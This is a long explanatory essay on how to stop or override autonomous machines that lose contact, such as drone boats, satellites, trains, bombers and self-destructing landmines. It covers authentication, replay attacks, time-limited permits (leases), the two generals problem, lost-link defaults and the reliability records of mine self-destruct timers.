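# Authenticated remote shutdown and override for autonomous systems that operate out of contact

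## What does it take to stop a machine that is out of contact?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions using its own sensors and software, without waiting for a person to steer it. Many such machines are sometimes out of contact, meaning that they and their owners cannot exchange messages for some period. Sea water blocks most radio signals to a submarine drone, the horizon can block signals between an aircraft and its ground station, and an enemy may jam the frequencies that both vehicles depend on. Sometimes the owner chooses silence because a transmission would reveal the machine's position. An override is a human order that halts, redirects, reprograms or destroys a machine against its current instructions. The simplest override is the stop order, a command for a running machine to halt.

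The conditions that call for autonomy also block a stop order. The war in Ukraine is the clearest current example. According to *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, jamming disrupts satellite navigation, control channels and data links, and developers have responded with software that continues the programmed task after the operator's signal is lost. The same jamming would also block an order to turn back. One specialist UNN interviewed imagined a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself and said a system error on the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians. Such errors are possible because the technology is still immature. In Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judges that drones able to operate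 with little or no human intervention remain short of their promise.

### A patrol boat with one contact a day

Suppose a navy sends out an unmanned patrol boat for 30 days. The boat keeps radio silence except for one chance of contact each day, at a fixed hour.

The boat is invented, but real ones are similar. In *Spotlight on sea drones after unmanned rescue of US helicopter crew*, the Reuters reporter Stone describes the Corsair, a 7.3-metre autonomous vessel that picked up two US Army helicopter crew members. Its manufacturer says it has a range of 1,000 nautical miles. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* that the US Navy also plans to order 30 medium-sized drone boats, ten from each of three companies. A month later, Seck (2026) reported a first deployment in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one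 deploys*.

Suppose an officer ashore decides, one hour after the daily contact, that the boat must halt. The next chance to send the order is 23 hours away. At 10 knots, the boat will cover 230 nautical miles before then, and another 240 if a storm or a jammer blocks that contact.

### Four requirements

For any override, the order has to arrive, the machine has to recognise it as genuine and obey it, and the owner has to receive confirmation that the machine has obeyed. Each of these four steps can fail by itself.

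In July 2023, commands stopped reaching Voyager 2, a NASA probe more than 12 billion miles from Earth. The probe had carried out a series of genuine, planned commands that inadvertently turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. NASA JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reports that this left the spacecraft unable to receive commands or send back data, although it was otherwise working normally.

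On American freight trains, a device on the last car can apply the brakes when it receives a radio command from the locomotive, but it has no reliable way to authenticate the command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that the link relies on a checksum, a number computed from the message itself. A checksum lets the receiver detect transmission errors, but it involves no secret, so anyone who knows the formula can compute a correct one. An attacker with a software-defined radio could therefore send their own brake commands, though CISA knew of no public case of this. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) describes unauthorised use of the Polish railways' emergency radio signal, which stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions and apparently required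 nothing more elaborate than a walkie-talkie. A machine can also reject a genuine order from its owner if its key is damaged or its clock is wrong.

The standard example of a failure to obey commands is Galaxy 15, a communications satellite that stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat, on April 5, 2010. Intelsat and the manufacturer sent it between 150,000 and 200,000 commands over nearly four weeks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Satellite goes rogue, threatens other spacecraft*, and none had any effect. Space News' *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* (2011) gives Intelsat's explanation that an electrostatic discharge had disrupted the onboard software, leaving the satellite unable to take commands. It drifted for more than eight months with its transmitter on, and Intelsat had to work out 15 separate procedures to keep it from interfering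 with other satellites' signals as it passed them. The satellite began accepting commands again by accident, when its battery drained completely and the loss of power reset the command unit, according to SatNews' *Intelsat… Control Gained Of Galaxy 15* (2011).

Operators may wait a long time for confirmation that a command worked, as they did with Voyager 2. NASA used a large antenna in Canberra to "shout" an order to the misaligned probe to turn back towards Earth. The signal took 18.5 hours to arrive and the reply took as long to return, so controllers learned that the order had worked only 37 hours after sending it, about 18.5 hours after the probe had obeyed.

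A wait of this kind matters more when the machine carries weapons. If the patrol boat halts but jamming blocks its acknowledgement, the navy cannot tell whether the boat stopped, never received the order, or received it and did not stop. It must still decide whether to wait another day or send something after the boat.

### What counts as stopping

Halting ends the machine's current activity, and redirecting gives it a new course or task, such as sailing home. Reprogramming changes how it behaves from then on. After Galaxy 15 recovered, for example, Intelsat and the manufacturer designed three software patches for it and its sister satellites, mainly to keep them responding to commands after a similar discharge. Reprogramming is the most useful of these powers to a legitimate owner and the most dangerous in anyone else's hands, because the navy could lose the boat to a forged software update,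 rather than just a patrol as with a forged halt.

Destroying the machine is the last resort, and the only override that can work without relying on the machine's own systems. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) opens with an example from October 2024, when Russia shot down one of its own S-70 drones, a large stealthy aircraft, after it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory. This method requires a weapon within range, and an owner whose boat is somewhere in several thousand square miles of sea may not have one.

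Civilian shipping rules define override more narrowly. In its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, defines it as taking over control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. The code is non-mandatory, covers cargo ships and took effect on July 1, 2026. According to the legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz's summary in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, an override for navigation should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and immediately available. The code does not apply to warships, and an override from shore would not be immediately available on a patrol boat with one contact a day.

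A stop also has to leave the machine in a safe state. This state is usually easy to identify for factory machines but harder for vehicles. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, gives the factory examples of cutting power to a machine's motor and opening a valve to relieve pressure.

A boat that cuts its engine stays afloat but drifts, perhaps onto rocks or into a shipping lane, and other vessels can hit it. Jeans reported for Reuters that during a US naval test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly and, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit it and vaulted over its deck. The IMO's code addresses this problem by requiring a "fallback state", which the designers define in advance and the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. A ship may have several fallback states. For example, it might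 drift in open ocean but anchor close to a coast.

An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its safe state is a landing or, while the fuel lasts, a circle over empty ground. A drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs down. A missile in flight can't land, circle or hover, so stopping it means disarming the warhead, steering it to fall where it will hurt nobody, or breaking it up in the air. A satellite stays in orbit whatever commands it is sent, so its safe state depends mostly on what it transmits and whether it keeps receiving commands. Intelsat's Galaxy 15 drifted out of its slot for months, and its working transmitter was a danger to nearby satellites. Intelsat's engineers put it into a protective "safe mode" as soon as they regained control.

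### Missed stops and false stops

An override can fail in two ways: a missed stop, where the machine keeps running although its rightful owner wants it halted, and a false stop, where it halts although the owner wants it to run. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for industrial plants have long made the same distinction. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* contrasts a false trip with a failure that prevents the automatic protection from acting. Another textbook, *Safety Instrumented Systems*, calls the unwanted shutdown a "nuisance trip" and notes that the official term, "safe failure", is unpopular because there is nothing safe about it. False stops are unsafe for a navy too, because they can leave a working boat adrift where an enemy can collect it.

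Making one error less likely tends to make the other more likely, because a machine that stops on weaker evidence will also stop by mistake more often. Suppose a receiver on the patrol boat has a 1 per cent chance of failing to act on a genuine stop order, and a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a false stop signal at some point in the patrol. The navy can fit more than one receiver and choose how many must agree before the boat stops. If the receivers fail independently, the chances are as follows.

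| Arrangement | Missed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two, either can halt the boat | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Two, both must agree | 2% | 0.0001% |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

With two receivers, the navy has to decide which error matters more. Three receivers make both errors less likely than one receiver does, so a designer who can pay for the extra hardware can ease the trade-off. But the figures hold only if the receivers fail independently. A jammer that blocks one receiver will probably block all three, and then the voting rule makes no difference.

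The remaining rule is for what the boat should do when it receives no messages. The trade-off applies fully here, because the boat cannot tell from silence what its owner wants. One of the changes that followed the Galaxy 15 failure makes the transmitter shut down if certain ground commands have not arrived within 21 days. This works as a time-limited permit, which lapses unless the owner renews it. The rule limits how long a satellite that can't receive commands can go on transmitting, but it would also switch off a healthy one whose ground station had been out of action for three weeks.

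### Keys, replay and firmware

The train brakes failed at authentication, which means verifying the source of a message or the identity of a device. Cryptography offers two main ways to authenticate an order.

One method relies on a shared secret key. Before departure, the navy generates a long random number, *k*, stores it in the boat and keeps a copy ashore. To send a message *m*, the shore station uses a public formula to compute a short tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), called a message authentication code. It then transmits *m* and *t* together. The boat repeats the calculation with its own copy of *k* and accepts the order only if the result equals *t*. An altered order will not match its tag, and with a good formula, a forger without *k* can do little better than guess. For a 128-bit tag, each guess has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. The same key is used to check tags and to make them,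 so anyone who captures the boat and extracts *k* can issue valid orders to every other boat that shares it.

Digital signatures remove that drawback by using a pair of keys, which the navy generates together. The private key stays ashore and produces a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). The boat carries only the public key and uses it to check the signature with Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. The scheme is secure as long as nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so captors can't use a captured boat's key to sign commands. The boat must still protect its public key against substitution, because an intruder who replaced it with their own could sign commands that the boat would accept. Signatures are also longer than tags (64 bytes for a common type, compared with 16 for a tag), which can matter on a slow underwater link.

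Neither method prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. If the navy orders the boat to halt for repairs on day 3, an enemy can record the order and resend it on day 20, and its signature will still be valid. One defence is a nonce, a number used only once. The boat transmits a fresh random number, the navy includes it in the signed order, and the boat rejects any order that lacks it. This requires the boat to transmit first, which may reveal its position. A boat that only listens can use a counter instead. Each order carries a higher number than the one before, and the boat ignores any order whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. However, an enemy who jams order 17 while recording it can deliver it four days late, and the boat will accept it if it hasn't received a higher-numbered order in the meantime. The navy can prevent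 this by putting an expiry time in each order, provided that the boat's clock is right.

All of this checking happens on the boat, so it depends on the boat's firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware. Firmware determines which programs load, which stored key they read, and whether a "halt" command from the radio reaches the engine. Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* reports that Intelsat traced the satellite's long failure to respond to what appeared to be a firmware problem in the subsystems that handle telemetry and commands. That fault cleared after the battery ran flat, but hostile firmware could survive a restart. It could also let the boat receive a stop order, verify the signature correctly, send back a confirmation and keep going.

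## Can a stop be guaranteed over a link that may be cut?

If an enemy can block every message, no owner can guarantee that a stop order will arrive. Repeating the order improves the odds, but every copy can fail. Even over a link that usually works, no exchange of messages can guarantee that both ends will agree on what to do. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

### The two generals problem

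Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy army. If only one attacks, the enemy will slaughter his troops, so they must both attack or both retreat. They can communicate only by carrier pigeon, and some pigeons never arrive. The computer scientist Jim Gray described the problem in 1978, and the textbook *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) traces it to an earlier paper, where it appeared under a different name. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) calls it the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

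The patrol boat faces the same problem if the navy wants it to halt at an agreed place, where a recovery ship will take it in tow. Each should go ahead only if the other does. If the boat halts and the ship does not come, an enemy may capture the boat. If the ship comes but the boat has not halted, the ship's crew will meet an armed vessel still carrying out its mission.

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* sets three requirements for any procedure the two sides might use. Both must reach the same decision (agreement). If both start with the same preference and every message arrives, they must decide on that preference (validity). Both must also decide within a fixed number of rounds of messages (termination). To show that no procedure meets all three, suppose that one does:

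1. Start with a case in which both sides want to go ahead and every message arrives. By validity, both go ahead.
2. Remove the last message that arrived. Its sender receives exactly what it received before, so it still goes ahead. By agreement, the other side does too.
3. Keep removing the last message until none arrives. Both sides still go ahead, in complete silence.
4. Change the boat's preference to calling the meeting off. The ship hears nothing in either case, so it still goes ahead, and by agreement so does the boat. Then change the ship's preference, with the same result.
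5. Put the messages back one at a time, earliest first. The sender of each one cannot tell whether it arrived, so the decision stays the same. In the end both sides want to call the meeting off, every message arrives, and both go ahead anyway. This contradicts validity.

Extra acknowledgements don't help, because whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge* proves more generally that the parties cannot attain common knowledge where communication is not guaranteed. Common knowledge means that each party knows a fact, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

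The proof still allows the boat to receive a stop order, and the navy to receive the acknowledgement, when the link works. It rules out only a procedure that always brings both sides to the same decision. A machine that stops by itself when it receives no signal does not need such a procedure.

### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction between safety and liveness properties helps to explain the difference. A safety property holds if some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property holds if some good thing eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this precise by treating a program's execution as an infinite sequence of states. An execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the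 property.

"The boat eventually receives the stop order" is a liveness property, because the order could still arrive after any period of silence, and the boat can't make it arrive sooner. "The boat never runs for more than 72 hours on one renewal" is a safety property, which the boat can enforce with a clock and an engine cutoff switch. "The order arrives within 24 hours" is also a safety property, since it fails at a definite moment, but the boat can't enforce it because it doesn't control the link.

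Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. Here, the liveness property is that the boat keeps working for as long as the navy wishes, and the safety property is that it never runs beyond its permission. When the link fails, a time-limited permit preserves safety but not liveness. If a renewal is lost, the boat stops even though the navy wanted it to continue, whereas losing a stop order would leave it running. "Safety" is meant only in this technical sense, since a boat that obeys its permit can still drift into another ship.

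### Leases

Computer scientists call a time-limited permit a lease. Cary Gray and David Cheriton (1989) proposed leases for file servers in *Leases*. Workstations keep local copies of files to save time, and those copies go out of date when someone changes the original. Under a lease, the server promises not to change a file for, say, ten seconds unless the workstation approves. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the server waits for the ten seconds to pass and then makes the change.

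Most earlier file systems went to one of two extremes. Some checked with the server every time a user opened a file, much as a remotely piloted machine depends on constant contact. The later version of the Andrew file system let workstations use their copies until the server notified them of a change, in effect giving them an unlimited permit that only a stop order could end. If the notice failed to arrive, the server changed the file anyway and the workstation could keep using the old copy, although a check every ten minutes limited how long this could last. In Gray and Cheriton's analysis, a ten-second lease reduced checking traffic to a tenth of what constant checking required.

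A lease relies on clocks. The more serious errors are a slow clock on the boat, which makes the boat stop late, and a fast clock ashore, which may lead the navy to assume too early that the boat has halted. Gray and Cheriton regarded the opposite errors as harmless for file servers, where they only create extra traffic. But a fast clock on the patrol boat causes an early stop, which could matter if a renewal was about to arrive.

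The clocks don't have to be perfect, as long as the owner knows how far they can drift. An error of 50 parts per million adds about 13 seconds over 72 hours, in which a boat at 10 knots travels about 70 metres. If nobody corrects the clock during a 30-day patrol, the error can reach 130 seconds, which the navy can allow for. A forged time signal is much more serious, because it could make the boat treat an expired permit as valid.

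Gray and Cheriton also have the holder shorten its lease to allow for the message's travel time. An enemy could stretch that time by recording a renewal and delivering it days later, so each renewal needs a fixed expiry time, as a stop order does. The boat's software must also enforce that expiry time. One way to avoid relying on the software is to use an authenticated watchdog timer, which resets the device unless a fresh signed message arrives.

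### A three-day permit for the patrol boat

Suppose each daily contact renews the boat's permit for 72 hours, with a few minutes' grace so that the third contact after a renewal can still renew it. The length of the permit, *L*, is then 72 hours, and the interval between contacts, *C*, is 24 hours.

To revoke the permit, the navy stops renewing it. It should also send a stop order at every contact, but the boat will halt even if none arrives. If the navy decides to revoke just after a contact, the boat can run for another 72 hours and cover 720 nautical miles. The remaining time is about 48 hours if the decision comes just before a contact, when the last renewal is almost a day old, and less if the boat had already missed some renewals. The delay therefore never exceeds *L* plus the grace period and the clock error.

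Once that time has passed, the navy can send the recovery ship without waiting for an acknowledgement. Gray and Cheriton make the same point about leases, that one can draw a conclusion from the passage of time even without communication. The navy is still uncertain about a boat it wants to keep running. It may not know whether its renewals arrive, so a boat it believes to be on patrol may be adrift.

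To cause a false stop, a jammer has to block every contact until the permit lapses. That takes about 72 hours of continuous jamming if it begins just after a contact, and about 48 if it begins just before one. In general, it takes between *L* − *C* and *L*. A jammer who knows the contact hour needs only three short bursts.

Contacts also fail by chance. Suppose each one succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that three particular contacts all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. A 30-day patrol contains 28 sets of three consecutive contacts. Allowing for overlaps between these sets, the chance of at least three misses in a row at some point during the patrol is about 17 per cent. The same calculation gives the figures for other permits.

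| Permit | Longest delay in stopping | Continuous jamming needed for a false stop | Chance of an accidental false stop in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24 hours | 0 to 24 hours | 99.9% |
| 3 days | 72 hours | 48 to 72 hours | 17% |
| 5 days | 120 hours | 96 to 120 hours | 0.7% |
| 7 days | 168 hours | 144 to 168 hours | 0.025% (about 1 in 4,000) |

If stop orders were lost only at random, the seven-day permit would be an easy choice. An order repeated at every contact would have a 99.2 per cent chance of arriving by the third attempt, so the boat would hardly ever keep running for the whole week.

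### Why jamming changes the odds

Jamming breaks the assumption that contacts fail independently, because a jammer that blocked yesterday's contact is probably still in the area today. If 6 of the 30 contacts fail, the same 20 per cent as before, but a single six-day jamming campaign causes all of them, a three-day permit is certain to lapse. A seven-day permit would survive, but one more jammed contact would make it lapse too. The enemy can also choose when to jam, and may well choose the week when the navy most needs to reach the boat.

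The two generals problem shows the same difference between random message loss and loss caused by an opponent. Neither case allows certainty, but the two sides can try to make disagreement unlikely. For random losses, *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Patt-Shamir, 2026) gives the lowest possible chance of disagreement between two parties after *r* rounds as (min{*p*² + *q*², *q*})ʳ, where each message arrives with probability *p* and fails with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0.8, this chance is 0.2ʳ, or 1 in 3,125 after five rounds.

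Adding rounds reduces the risk of disagreement far more slowly when an adversary chooses which messages fail. In a procedure by Varghese and Lynch, one side secretly picks a random number from 1 to *R*, the number of rounds, and includes it in its messages. Each side also keeps a count of how far the exchange has got. The count reaches 1 when a side has heard whether the other wants to go ahead, 2 when it has heard that the other reached 1, and so on. A side goes ahead only if both wanted to, it has received the secret number, and its count is at least that high. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the sides disagree only if the counts differ and the secret number equals the higher one. The adversary can choose where to cut the exchange but cannot see the number, so its chance of causing a disagreement is at most 1 in *R*.

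Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no procedure can guarantee a lower chance than this. Five rounds therefore leave a 1 in 5 chance of disagreement in the worst case. Reducing that to 1 in 3,125 would take 3,125 rounds, or more than eight years at one round a day. The two results use slightly different validity conditions, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference hardly matters with a gap this large.

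### Tolerance and delay

If a boat relies on messages to know when to stop, jamming can delay a stop for about as long as the boat is required to tolerate silence. Suppose the navy requires the boat to keep working through any silence of up to *T* hours. Just after a contact, the navy decides to stop the boat, but an enemy jams all messages from then on. The boat cannot distinguish this from a link failure during which the navy still wants it to run, so it keeps going for *T* hours.

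This argument applies to any software whose only inputs are the messages and a clock. A permit is close to optimal. It can delay a stop by up to *L* and withstands at least *L* − *C* of jamming, so the two figures differ by no more than one contact interval. The navy can't have a boat that keeps operating through six days of jamming and also reliably stops within three days of a decision to stop it. The 21-day rule that followed the Galaxy 15 failure involves the same trade-off.

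### Ways to ease the trade

The navy could fit the boat with three separate radio links. If each works on 80 per cent of days, independently of the others, at least one will work on 99.2 per cent of days. The chance of an accidental false stop under the three-day permit falls from 17 per cent to about 1 in 70,000. Even a two-day permit would lapse by accident on only about 1 patrol in 540. Extra links let the navy shorten the permit, provided that a broken mast or a power failure doesn't disable all of them. They also force an enemy to jam more frequencies, but if the enemy jams them all, the permit works just as it would with one link.

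A channel that was certain to work whenever another failed would help much more. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (Godard and Perdereau, 2021) works out which patterns of message loss still make agreement impossible when the enemy can never block both directions at once. For a related model in which at least one message gets through in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved a lower bound on the chance of disagreement that shrinks by a factor of three with each round, rather than as 1/*R*. That leaves room for a much better procedure, but they did not give one that reaches the bound. It is hard to see how a navy could be sure of having such a channel when its opponent controls the jamming.

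Relays, such as an aircraft or another vessel, could pass messages to the boat more often. They would not need the navy's private key, so a captured relay could withhold or delay orders but not forge them. Suppose relays give the boat a contact every six hours, again with an 80 per cent chance of success each time. A one-day permit would then carry about a 14 per cent chance of an accidental false stop during the patrol. That is slightly better than the three-day permit with daily contact, and the longest delay is a third as long. More frequent contact also gives a stop order more chances to arrive. But the one-day permit would still be vulnerable to jamming, since 18 to 24 hours of it would be enough to stop the boat.

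**Shorter permits near sensitive areas.** The boat could carry a permit that lasts seven days in the open ocean, but need one renewed within the past 24 hours to enter a busy strait. This limits how long a stop can be delayed where a missed stop would do the most harm. It also makes false stops more likely in the strait, where a drifting boat is especially dangerous and an enemy on shore may find jamming easier. The boat also has to know where it is, and jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the command link.

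**Limits on place and ammunition.** A permit can restrict what the boat does as well as how long it does it. If the navy authorises the boat to operate only inside a box 50 miles across, a boat that misses a stop command may keep operating for a week but should not reach a foreign coast. This again depends on reliable navigation. A limit on ammunition needs neither navigation nor a clock. A lock that releases four rounds and then requires a new authorisation caps the number of shots, however long the link is down. A supplier could build similar limits into exported weapons. The drawback for the navy is that the boat may run out of permission in the middle of a fight, with no link to ask for more.

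Fuel limits how long a boat can run, and no forged message can extend that limit. At 10 knots, a boat with a range of 1,000 nautical miles, like the Corsair, can travel for about 100 hours. A seven-day permit would outlast the fuel and so would not shorten the voyage, but its expiry could still switch off the weapons of a boat drifting without fuel.

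## What should a machine do when it hears nothing?

When its permit lapses or its control signal disappears, a machine follows its lost-link procedure, the behaviour its designers programmed for that case. In most procedures, the machine continues its task, holds where it is, returns home, stops, or destroys itself.

A machine cannot tell from silence what its owner wants, so the best default depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *q* be the chance, given the silence, that the owner wants the machine halted. Let *M* be the harm from continuing when the owner wants it to halt, and *F* the harm from halting when the owner wants it to continue. Halting has the lower expected harm when *qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*, or equivalently when *q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 50 times *F*, a naval patrol boat should halt once there is more than a 1 in 51 chance that the navy wants it to. If *M* and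 *F* are equal, it should keep going until that chance passes one half.

An enemy with a jammer can trigger the default without a key, so the designer also has to consider what the enemy would gain from each possible default.

| Response | Safest when | What an enemy gains by causing silence |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The task is harmless, or breaking it off midway is dangerous | The owner cannot call the machine off, even after a ceasefire |
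| Hold | The outage will probably be short and the machine can wait safely | A target that stays in one place and uses up its fuel |
| Return | The way home is clear and navigation works without the link | The mission ends, and the machine may reveal its base |
| Stop | The machine is harmless at rest and the owner can collect it | The mission ends, and the enemy may capture the machine |
| Self-destroy | Capture would be worse than loss, and nobody is nearby | A radio transmitter is enough to destroy the machine |

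Designers can combine these responses. The patrol boat might lock its weapons at once, wait six hours in case the link recovers, and then sail to a quiet anchorage. This sequence handles a short outage well, but an enemy who keeps jamming the link will still make the boat leave for the anchorage.

### Bombers that turned back without an order

In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command, which operated the country's nuclear bombers, faced an extreme version of this choice. Radar might give very little warning of a Soviet attack, so the bombers had to take off quickly, but the warning might be false.

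The solution was a procedure first called "Fail Safe" and later positive control. Crews took off on an alert and flew towards their targets, but turned for home at a set point unless they had received a "go" word. The US Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* told the Joint Chiefs that, from March 1, 1958, the command was to launch its alert force automatically under this procedure in a defence emergency. Time magazine compared the idea to a train's dead man's throttle, which triggers an emergency stop when the driver lets go. It also reported that crews could not arm their weapons before the turn-back point.

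Each crew in effect had permission to fly only as far as a line on the map. A bomber that did not receive the "go" word turned back, so a broken radio could not start a war. In tests, the word reached 95 per cent of aircraft, so 1 in 20 would have turned back from an attack the government had ordered. That was a small loss when *M* was as large as an accidental nuclear war.

The memorandum went too far in claiming that launching the bombers on a false alert would carry not "the slightest risk", because a crew could still mishear a message or accept a forged one. The 95 per cent figure came from tests, and in a war, Soviet jamming or a strike on the transmitters could have sent home far more than a twentieth of the force.

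Past the turn-back point, the default reversed, and a crew that had received the "go" word would continue if it heard nothing more. Only a stop order could bring it back, and that order, like any message, might not arrive. The procedure therefore protected much better against starting an attack by mistake than against failing to cancel one.

### Space probes that treat silence as a fault

A probe near Saturn faces no jamming, and its operators always want to stay in contact, so if commands stop arriving, something has probably broken, possibly on the probe itself. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore gives most of its deep-space probes a command-loss timer. If the timer runs out before a new command arrives, the probe starts searching for a working radio configuration.

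Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a timer that counts down continuously and resets to its full value, usually several days, with every command from Earth. If the timer reaches zero, the probe responds as if it can no longer receive commands.

If Cassini, the NASA probe that orbited Saturn, stopped receiving commands, it first entered safe mode. It switched off non-essential equipment, pointed its main antenna at the Sun and put its radio into a known state. It then waited 15 hours for controllers to try to reach it. If they failed, it began swapping its radio components for spares, pausing five to seven hours after each group of changes so that controllers could try again. Its last step was to switch to the backup main computer, after which the cycle started again. A single command from Earth would end the search and leave the probe in the configuration that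 had worked.

JPL's other fault responses shut themselves off after their last step so that a false alarm can't keep them repeating. The command-loss response keeps repeating, because a probe that stopped trying to restore contact with Earth would be lost for good. Its long countdown prevents short gaps in contact from triggering it. Morgan calls such a delay a persistence filter.

A probe should sometimes continue despite a fault. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995) sets the main aim as reaching a safe state in which the craft can still receive commands, except during critical events. Completing the event then comes before the safety of the spacecraft, according to Morgan. A probe that paused halfway through the engine burn to enter orbit might miss the planet.

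The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* provides an onboard sequence that continues the mission if either Voyager probe permanently loses the ability to receive commands. The probes are now beyond the planets, where one that carries on threatens nobody and may still send back data, so *M* is close to zero and continuing is clearly the right default.

### Landmines with a timer

A conventional landmine also keeps operating when it receives no signal, with much worse results. Its owner cannot shut it down remotely, and it may stay active for years after the war. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the recent use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020.

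Some mines carry a timer that destroys them after a set period. The timer works like a permit that nobody can renew, and it is probably the most widely deployed shutdown mechanism that doesn't need a message. In 2002 the United States had more than 15 million such mines in its stockpile.

The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets standards for these timers. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, at least 90 per cent of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup called self-deactivation, in which an essential component, such as the battery, runs out for good. With both features, no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standards unless they lie inside a marked and monitored area. For scattered anti-vehicle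 mines, the protocol requires such features only "to the extent feasible".

American self-destructing mines had their largest combat test in the 1991 Gulf War. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examined the results in *Military Operations* (2002). The mines had three timer settings: 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days. They were designed to explode after 80 to 100 per cent of the set time, so a four-hour mine could go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes. The designers had accepted some early explosions to avoid late ones. If the timer failed, the battery was supposed to die within 120 days.

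The Pentagon said the mines' self-destruction was 99.99 per cent reliable. At that rate, the roughly 118,000 mines that US forces reported using should have left about 12 duds, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors of Kuwait reported 1,977 duds there.

The contractor's count has at least one serious problem. It includes 746 artillery-fired anti-tank mines of one type, although the Pentagon reported firing only 432. The count for the Gator, an air-dropped system that made up nearly all the mines used, does not have this problem. In that sector alone, the contractor found 1,046 Gator duds out of 116,770 dropped, or 0.9 per cent, which is about 90 times the failure rate the Pentagon claimed.

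The US Department of Defense replied that GAO's draft contained factual inaccuracies and speculation. It questioned the contractor's data in particular, suggesting that the clearance teams might have misidentified some mines. GAO answered that the department had supplied no alternative figures and had used the same data in its own study. The department's manager for mine programmes had also visited the clearance work and judged the record-keeping thorough and accurate.

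Some Pentagon experts suggested that US forces had used many thousands more mines than they recorded. Record-keeping was certainly poor. One Army report said that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without recording them. But unrecorded mines cannot make the 99.99 per cent figure correct. At that rate, 1,977 duds would imply nearly 20 million mines, and the forces sent to the Gulf had taken about 2.2 million.

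A better defence is that a dud is not necessarily a live mine. The Pentagon said that 14 years of proving-ground tests on almost 67,000 mines had left none live. In a separate test of another system, 66 of 564 mines failed. Only one of the 66 was a dud that could still explode, and 24 had never armed. Many of the Kuwaiti duds may also never have armed. The clearance teams still treated them as hazardous, and some staff described what they believed were Gator mines exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war.

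The protocol came later, but its limits give a sense of scale. The reported duds were 1.7 per cent of all the mines used, well below the protocol's 10 per cent limit, though other sectors must have held more duds. The protocol also allows no more than 1 in 1,000 mines to still work after 120 days, which would have been about 118 mines here. Nobody established how many of the 1,977 duds still worked, so we cannot tell from the count whether the mines would have met this second limit.

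According to the Army's field manual, 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, a higher failure rate than the Pentagon's headline figure implied. Commanders were reluctant to use the mines where their own troops might have to pass. After the war, military reports recommended mines that soldiers could switch on and off remotely, which would add a stop order to the self-destruct timer.

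In 2020 the US Department of Defense allowed anti-personnel mines outside Korea but banned "persistent" ones, meaning those without self-destruction and self-deactivation. It also required mines to self-destruct within 30 days, whether troops laid them by hand or scattered them. The Biden administration later restricted anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. According to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed that restriction in a memo of December 2, 2025, and wanted a new policy without geographic limits. The memo, the US Department of War's *Review of the Department of War’s Policy on Landmines*, rescinded the rules implementing the earlier policy and called for a recommended replacement within 90 days.

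More than 90 days later, in April, Human Rights Watch was still asking what the policy was. It sent its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) after images from Iran appeared to show American Gator anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas. US Central Command had declined to tell CBS News whether it had used them. These mines have the same three timer settings as in 1991, and TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026) notes that they still do not always destroy themselves as intended.

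### Three fallbacks that failed

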